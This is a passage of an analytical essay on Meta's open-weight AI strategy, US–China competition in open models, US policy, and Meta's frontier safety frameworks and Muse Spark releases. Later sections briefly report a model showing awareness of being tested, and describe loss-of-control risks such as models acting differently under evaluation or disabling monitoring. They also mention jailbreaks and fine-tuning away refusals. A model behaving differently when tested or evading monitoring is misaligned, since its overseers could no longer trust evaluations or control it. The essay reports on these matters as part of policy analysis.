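ChatBIT probably had little military value. Its base model had about a thirtieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and the researchers added only 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this amount "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what it could achieve. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Their work did show that Meta's licence could not keep the Chinese military from using Llama. Meta told Reuters that any such use was unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing the restriction.

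The ban on military use restricted those who obeyed it, including American defence contractors and military researchers, while Chinese military researchers used Llama anyway. The following Monday, Clegg announced that Meta would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described this as an exception to the acceptable use policy. One contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

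William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar", partly because Chinese and American scientists work together so much. That supports Zuckerberg's view that the US could not deny China access to its models. Within three months, however, a Chinese company had an open model that Americans wanted, so access to American models was no longer the main issue.

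### China takes the lead in open models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. The release caused alarm in Washington, though SemiAnalysis later wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". By contrast, SemiAnalysis found that two Chinese models from summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

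By then, Chinese companies had a long lead in open models. Two American open models came out that same week in October: Muse Spark Open, from Meta, and Beam, from the start-up Reflection AI. Without them, Lambert (2026) counted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the two releases had cut the gap between the best Chinese and American open models roughly in half. Muse Spark Open still trailed GLM 5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July.

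Moonshot then moved ahead again with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 at launch, above GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Moonshot published the weights on November 4. On December 3, Raschka compared the leading models using another Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put them about three months apart. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

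The results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much the ranking depends on the test:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Muse Spark Open | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Business automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 49.7 | 69.5 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 61.2 |
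| Amazon's private software test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 28.1 | 85.3 |

Kimi beats Ergo on the first three and loses on the last, which Amazon wrote itself. Kimi also narrowly beats the closed model elsewhere, but the closed model is far ahead of both Kimi and Ergo on the last two, so Kimi's wins don't mean China has caught up with the American frontier.

Chinese models have also gained users. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can switch between models. An analysis in Lawfare found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of use among its top models in 2026. The 61% figure exaggerates their share of the whole market, since OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But well-known American companies do use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing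 US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reported that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a version of Kimi. Even a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

This evidence supports what the letter says about users. Cheap, capable models that people can adapt do attract developers, even across a bitter political rivalry. But it counts against the assumption that those developers would be using American models. The United States stayed ahead overall with closed models but lost the lead in open ones. This doesn't show whether openness would have kept America ahead, because most of its leading labs never tried it. It does show that the strategy depended on companies with no obligation to carry it out.

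The loss may be reversible. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese models with similar performance for their size. If Americans released a model as good as Kimi, many developers would probably switch to it. But this is also a problem for Clegg's argument, because a standard that users will drop for the next good model gives its country much less lasting influence than Linux or Android would.

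### Did governments come to support open models?

Zuckerberg predicted that governments would decide it was in their interest to support open source AI. The American government has largely done so, though more from fear of Chinese competition than from the hopes for prosperity and safety he emphasised.

A week after the letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave the first official verdict. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It also recommended that the government gather evidence on their risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

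In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, about 2.6 times the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open development outside a system meant to slow China down. The rule has had little practical effect, since the Commerce Department was not enforcing the licence requirement in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its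 Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted much of Clegg's case. The text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It proposes giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power and helping smaller businesses adopt open models, but leaves each developer to decide whether to release its weights. Two weeks later, in a post reported by Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Kratsios contrasted this with the year before, when, according to him, Washington had been debating a ban.

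By summer 2026, the US government was treating open models more lightly than closed ones. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government could not force a shutdown like this for a model whose weights had been published. Foreign companies that had built on Claude saw the risk of depending on a closed provider, which Zuckerberg had warned developers about.

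In August the White House gave AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the framework asked companies to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and left out American open-weight models at least until they made a breakthrough. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributed the exemption partly to a campaign led by the chip maker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. Nvidia and the group had feared restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy agreed that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but saw no reason to exempt them from safety testing. Testers can strip out a model's safeguards before testing it, as Mowshowitz wanted, which answers the usual objection that testing is pointless because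 users can remove them.

Official support for open models does not extend to Chinese ones. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, and Republican committee chairs in the House opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. By November the administration had not restricted the models, but AsiaOne reported that officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

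### What Zuckerberg proposes now

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that America could not keep its models from China. His August 2026 essay no longer mentions espionage and argues instead about how to slow Chinese labs and speed up American ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) noted that presenting Meta's open models as a challenge to Chinese ones gives the company a political argument for government support.

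He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which he says have slowed foreign labs. The Lawfare analysis argues instead that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the controls may have spurred Chinese progress. Neither establishes what would have happened without the controls. The administration shares Zuckerberg's view. In November 2026 it issued rules against remote use of advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

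Chip controls are in tension with open weights, because a release gives Chinese companies the product of a huge training run without the chips they would have needed to do it themselves. The two policies are compatible if the number of copies of a model each side can run matters most. But in that case, America's advantage comes from computing power, and openness reduces that advantage.

Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks Americans would end up with worse AI, controlled by fewer companies. Supporters of restrictions fear that American companies will come to depend on China. Controlling a downloaded copy of a model removes part of that danger. Airbnb, for example, says it runs Chinese models only through American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replied that some risks remain even then. A company that builds on Qwen also depends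 on Alibaba for the next version, as Llama's users depended on Meta.

His most contentious proposal is to loosen American limits on training data and distillation. He says American labs face restrictions that foreign ones don't, and that the law should protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". American open models might well improve faster under such a rule. But it would also cover a Chinese lab learning from Claude, which Kratsios and Bessent call theft. And it would help any company whose rivals have stronger models to copy, including Meta. Meta does not give others quite the same freedom. Its licence for Muse Spark Open also applies to the model's outputs, and Lambert points out that this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them.

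## Meta's rules for withholding models and what it released

Two months before Zuckerberg published his letter, Meta accepted that it might have to keep some models closed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies promised to say what level of risk they would find intolerable. Meta published its rules, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), on February 3, 2025, a week before the next summit, in Paris.

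### How the 2025 framework worked

Meta starts from six catastrophic outcomes rather than from what a model can do: three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential parts of the path from the model to the catastrophe. For example, one outcome is that people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact, and one of its scenarios is that small groups of such people can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta then works out which abilities a model would need for each scenario and tests for them. If the model lacks them, training continues; otherwise, Meta tests further, sometimes with uplift studies.

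An outcome must meet four criteria to make the list. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace how a model might cause it and simulate part of the path. It must be catastrophic, with devastating and potentially irreversible effects on a large scale. It must be net new, meaning that the same people could not already achieve it at the same scale and cost with existing tools. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that the harm comes at once or nobody can feasibly undo it. This last criterion leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as Mowshowitz's example of competing companies that each give their AI agents a little more authority.

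Meta then puts each model at one of three levels:

| Level | Meta's finding | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release, and limit access to a core research team |
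| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results |

Meta can still release a high-risk model once it has reduced the risk to moderate. When a model reaches the critical level, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers that would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework, and the model can drop to high. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who completes one part of an attack may still fail at the next, but it also lets Meta change the test after seeing the result.

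The framework keeps much of the letter's reasoning. The net new criterion, like Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine, concerns what a model adds to the tools people already have. Meta also repeats that outside scrutiny improves models and says it intends to keep releasing them openly. But the letter had presented openness as the safer choice in general, while the framework makes open release depend on each model's test results. Mowshowitz had said he would welcome Llama 3.1 from a company that accepted that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, and in the framework Meta accepted this on paper.

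The risk level also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. Meta's examples of safeguards include fine-tuning, filtering out misuse, screening for sanctioned users and blocking access from certain places. All of these except fine-tuning need a server that Meta or a partner controls. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk if offered as a service but high risk if its weights were released for download.

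### What the critics found

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but it also found serious gaps in the framework. The framework covered only misuse and left out loss of control, although experts expected agents that act with little supervision to be a major trend that year. In his letter, Zuckerberg had classed loss of control as an unintentional harm, which he expected openness to reduce.

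The group also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether Meta's model would still count if another model could enable the same attack. Meta's glossary suggests it would not, because a model uniquely enables a scenario only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under that definition, two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model as a reason why its own did not count.

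A related complaint was that Meta checked whether a model had all the abilities a scenario requires, so a model that helped with one important step might escape further mitigation. This is a little harsh, since Meta could still rate such a model high risk if it provided significant uplift. But the first round of tests decides which models are examined more closely, and a model missing one ability might never reach that stage.

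Meta set no numerical thresholds for uplift. It said the science of testing was not robust enough to support them, and it left the judgment to experts and senior managers. An arbitrary threshold would not have been much better, but without any threshold, or at least a published example of a borderline case, outsiders can't tell whether Meta has applied its own rules.

The baseline was a bigger problem. In an uplift study, Meta compares people who have the new model with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so the baseline shifts as new models come out. Zuckerberg's letter had avoided this by comparing models with what people could find through a search engine. There is a case for Meta's baseline when judging any single release, because withholding a model achieves little when anyone can download an equally capable one.

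### What Meta changed in 2026

On April 8, 2026, Meta published a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which addressed several of these criticisms. A model is now high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if other models could also contribute. An outcome is now net new if people could not achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", which restores something close to the letter's baseline. Meta also says it typically tests a version of the model without safety mitigations, as Mowshowitz had wanted.

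Loss of control is now a third area of risk. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems. The company looks for two failures that could lead to this. It might become unable to judge a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or unable to monitor the model in use, perhaps because the model disables the monitoring software. Meta thinks these risks may be about equally likely however it deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. If so, publishing the weights would make little difference to these risks, whereas the letter had counted on openness to help with them.

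The first version left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team, while the second gives them to the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the lab that builds the models. Meta promised to publish a preparedness report on each frontier release, with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It also promised to update a report promptly if the risk changed, for example if it opened a closed model.

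Meta softened some of the language, changing "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The first version already allowed models to proceed after mitigation, so this is mostly a change of emphasis. Meta also removed a sentence from the transparency section saying that it intended to keep releasing models openly, and the model it launched the same day was closed.

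### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

In the letter, Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 that April, but it was not the most advanced. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, judged that Meta was falling behind the leading labs despite its seemingly unlimited resources. They thought the real wake-up call was losing the lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek. Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI, at a valuation of about $30 billion, and hired its founder, Wang. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company began a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work around August 2025.

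In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg promised to bring superintelligence to everyone but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The Decoder took this to mean that Meta no longer planned to release its most advanced models. Zuckerberg had made no such reservation in his letter a year earlier, when Meta's best model was also the best open one.

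Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, confirmed that reading. According to *Life After Llama*, it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and matched a Llama 4 model while using less than a tenth of the training computation. People could use it free in Meta's app, and selected partners could try it through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Meta did not publish the weights, the number of parameters, the architecture or the training data. It had described most of these at length for Llama 3.

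### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applied the rules to Muse Spark, rating it high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta gave the high rating as a precaution because it had found enough ability that it could not rule out the model helping an attacker, though it had not shown that the model would.

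The change of baseline could easily have decided the rating. Meta tested the model on the steps most likely to hold back an attacker and compared it with three open models, which it did not name:

| Test of difficult steps | Muse Spark | Best-scoring open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark gave attackers little they couldn't already download, but it could no longer use that argument under the 2026 rules.

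Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The deployed system refused 98.0% of them on a biology test and 99.4% on a chemistry test, compared with 75.4% and 88.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta also set up systems to detect and deter people who kept trying to get dangerous answers, and to watch for suspicious behaviour over long periods. With these protections in place, it lowered the model's risk rating to moderate or below and launched it.

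That lower rating applies to Muse Spark as a service inside Meta AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban an account or fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks before launch, and Meta fixed most of them. A downloaded copy is protected only by its training, and its owner can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Muse Spark's refusals worked well against direct requests but less well against persistent attackers, against whom a service's monitoring matters most. Even with the refusals intact, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns got content Meta prohibits 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered all kinds of prohibited content, not only content about weapons.

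There was also reason to be cautious about the tests, because Apollo Research, an outside group, found that Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found evidence that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three involved dangerous abilities or influenced the launch, but Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could in principle make the whole set of results look credible.

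### What Meta opened, and on what terms

In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". He also wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, so Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. The directors would be a check on Wang, but probably a limited one, because the essay doesn't make clear whether they would review models before release or could block one, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

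Meta released the first new open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It has 30 billion parameters and, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*, can run on a home computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Meta used Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with none of Llama's limits on who may use a model or for what. For this small model, the terms were more generous than any Meta had offered with Llama 3.1.

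Meta was less forthcoming about larger models. Wang said that it was preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2, but when version 1.3 came out in September, the company would not say whether it would open that too. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models. Opening its best models would therefore not exempt Meta from the heaviest European rules.

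On October 12, Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and offered them only through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. Lambert placed them behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Three days later, Meta released the weights of a less capable model, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Lambert thinks it is probably version 1.2 with more safety training, in which case it lost only one point on the Artificial Analysis index.

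Meta gave the model that training so that it would resist misuse without a service's safeguards, and recommended that developers add their own. This should help with people who use the model unmodified and with companies that follow the advice. An attacker won't follow the advice, and can fine-tune away the new refusals along with the old ones. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be harder to undo, because the attacker would have to teach the model what it had never learned. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists such filtering among Muse Spark's protections, but Muse Spark still had enough knowledge to worry its testers.

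Muse Spark Open is a later version of a model that Meta had rated high before safeguards. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta evaluated it under a newer set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not set out those thresholds or explain how they differ from April's, so it is unclear why Meta now considered the model safe enough to download. Meta may have reduced the model's dangerous knowledge, or better tests may have eased its doubts, and either would be good news. It would not be good news if Meta had relaxed the rules or counted refusals that users can remove. Meta put detailed results in the model card and said that a full evaluation report would follow soon. A late report is a small failing for a hosted model, because the company can still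 act on criticism, but with open weights critics get the full evidence too late to change the decision.

The licence is much stricter than Glimmer's. According to Lambert, a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. That threshold, about $240 million a year, covers many mid-sized firms, whereas Llama 3.1's threshold of 700 million monthly users affected only a few giants. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a use policy. The licence allows internal research and applications. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but he thinks an untested custom licence is an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

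### Safety or business?

Both explanations fit the broad pattern, because more capable models are more dangerous and also worth more money. Meta gives away its small model with hardly any conditions, openly releases a larger one with many, and keeps the best for itself and its customers.

Evidence supports the safety explanation. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, relied on protections that work only on a server, and did more safety training before it released any weights. A company that cared only about money could have skipped that training. Zuckerberg also expressed caution in July 2025, before Meta had a strong closed model to sell.

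But the timing fits a business motive better. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that openness cost Meta nothing because it did not sell access to its models. Meta began selling access on July 9, 2026, when it launched a paid API for Muse Spark 1.1. Quartz (2026) reported that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for one of its models, and that the price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged. By the time Meta openly released a version of Muse Spark, it had two newer generations to sell.

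The licence's revenue threshold also suggests a commercial motive. It does nothing to stop terrorists or criminal gangs, and it mainly restricts established companies, which are the easiest to hold to account. It makes sense as a way to stop large firms from profiting from Meta's work without paying. Other developers of open models use similar clauses to get a share of the revenue when hosting companies sell access.

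Commercial reasons therefore probably explain most of what Meta withholds, while safety affects how it prepares the models it releases openly. Zuckerberg can still say he is giving people access, because the 2026 essay promises free or affordable use of Meta's models rather than the weights of all of them. But Muse Wonder's customers depend on Meta in much the way Zuckerberg had not wanted Meta to depend on Apple.
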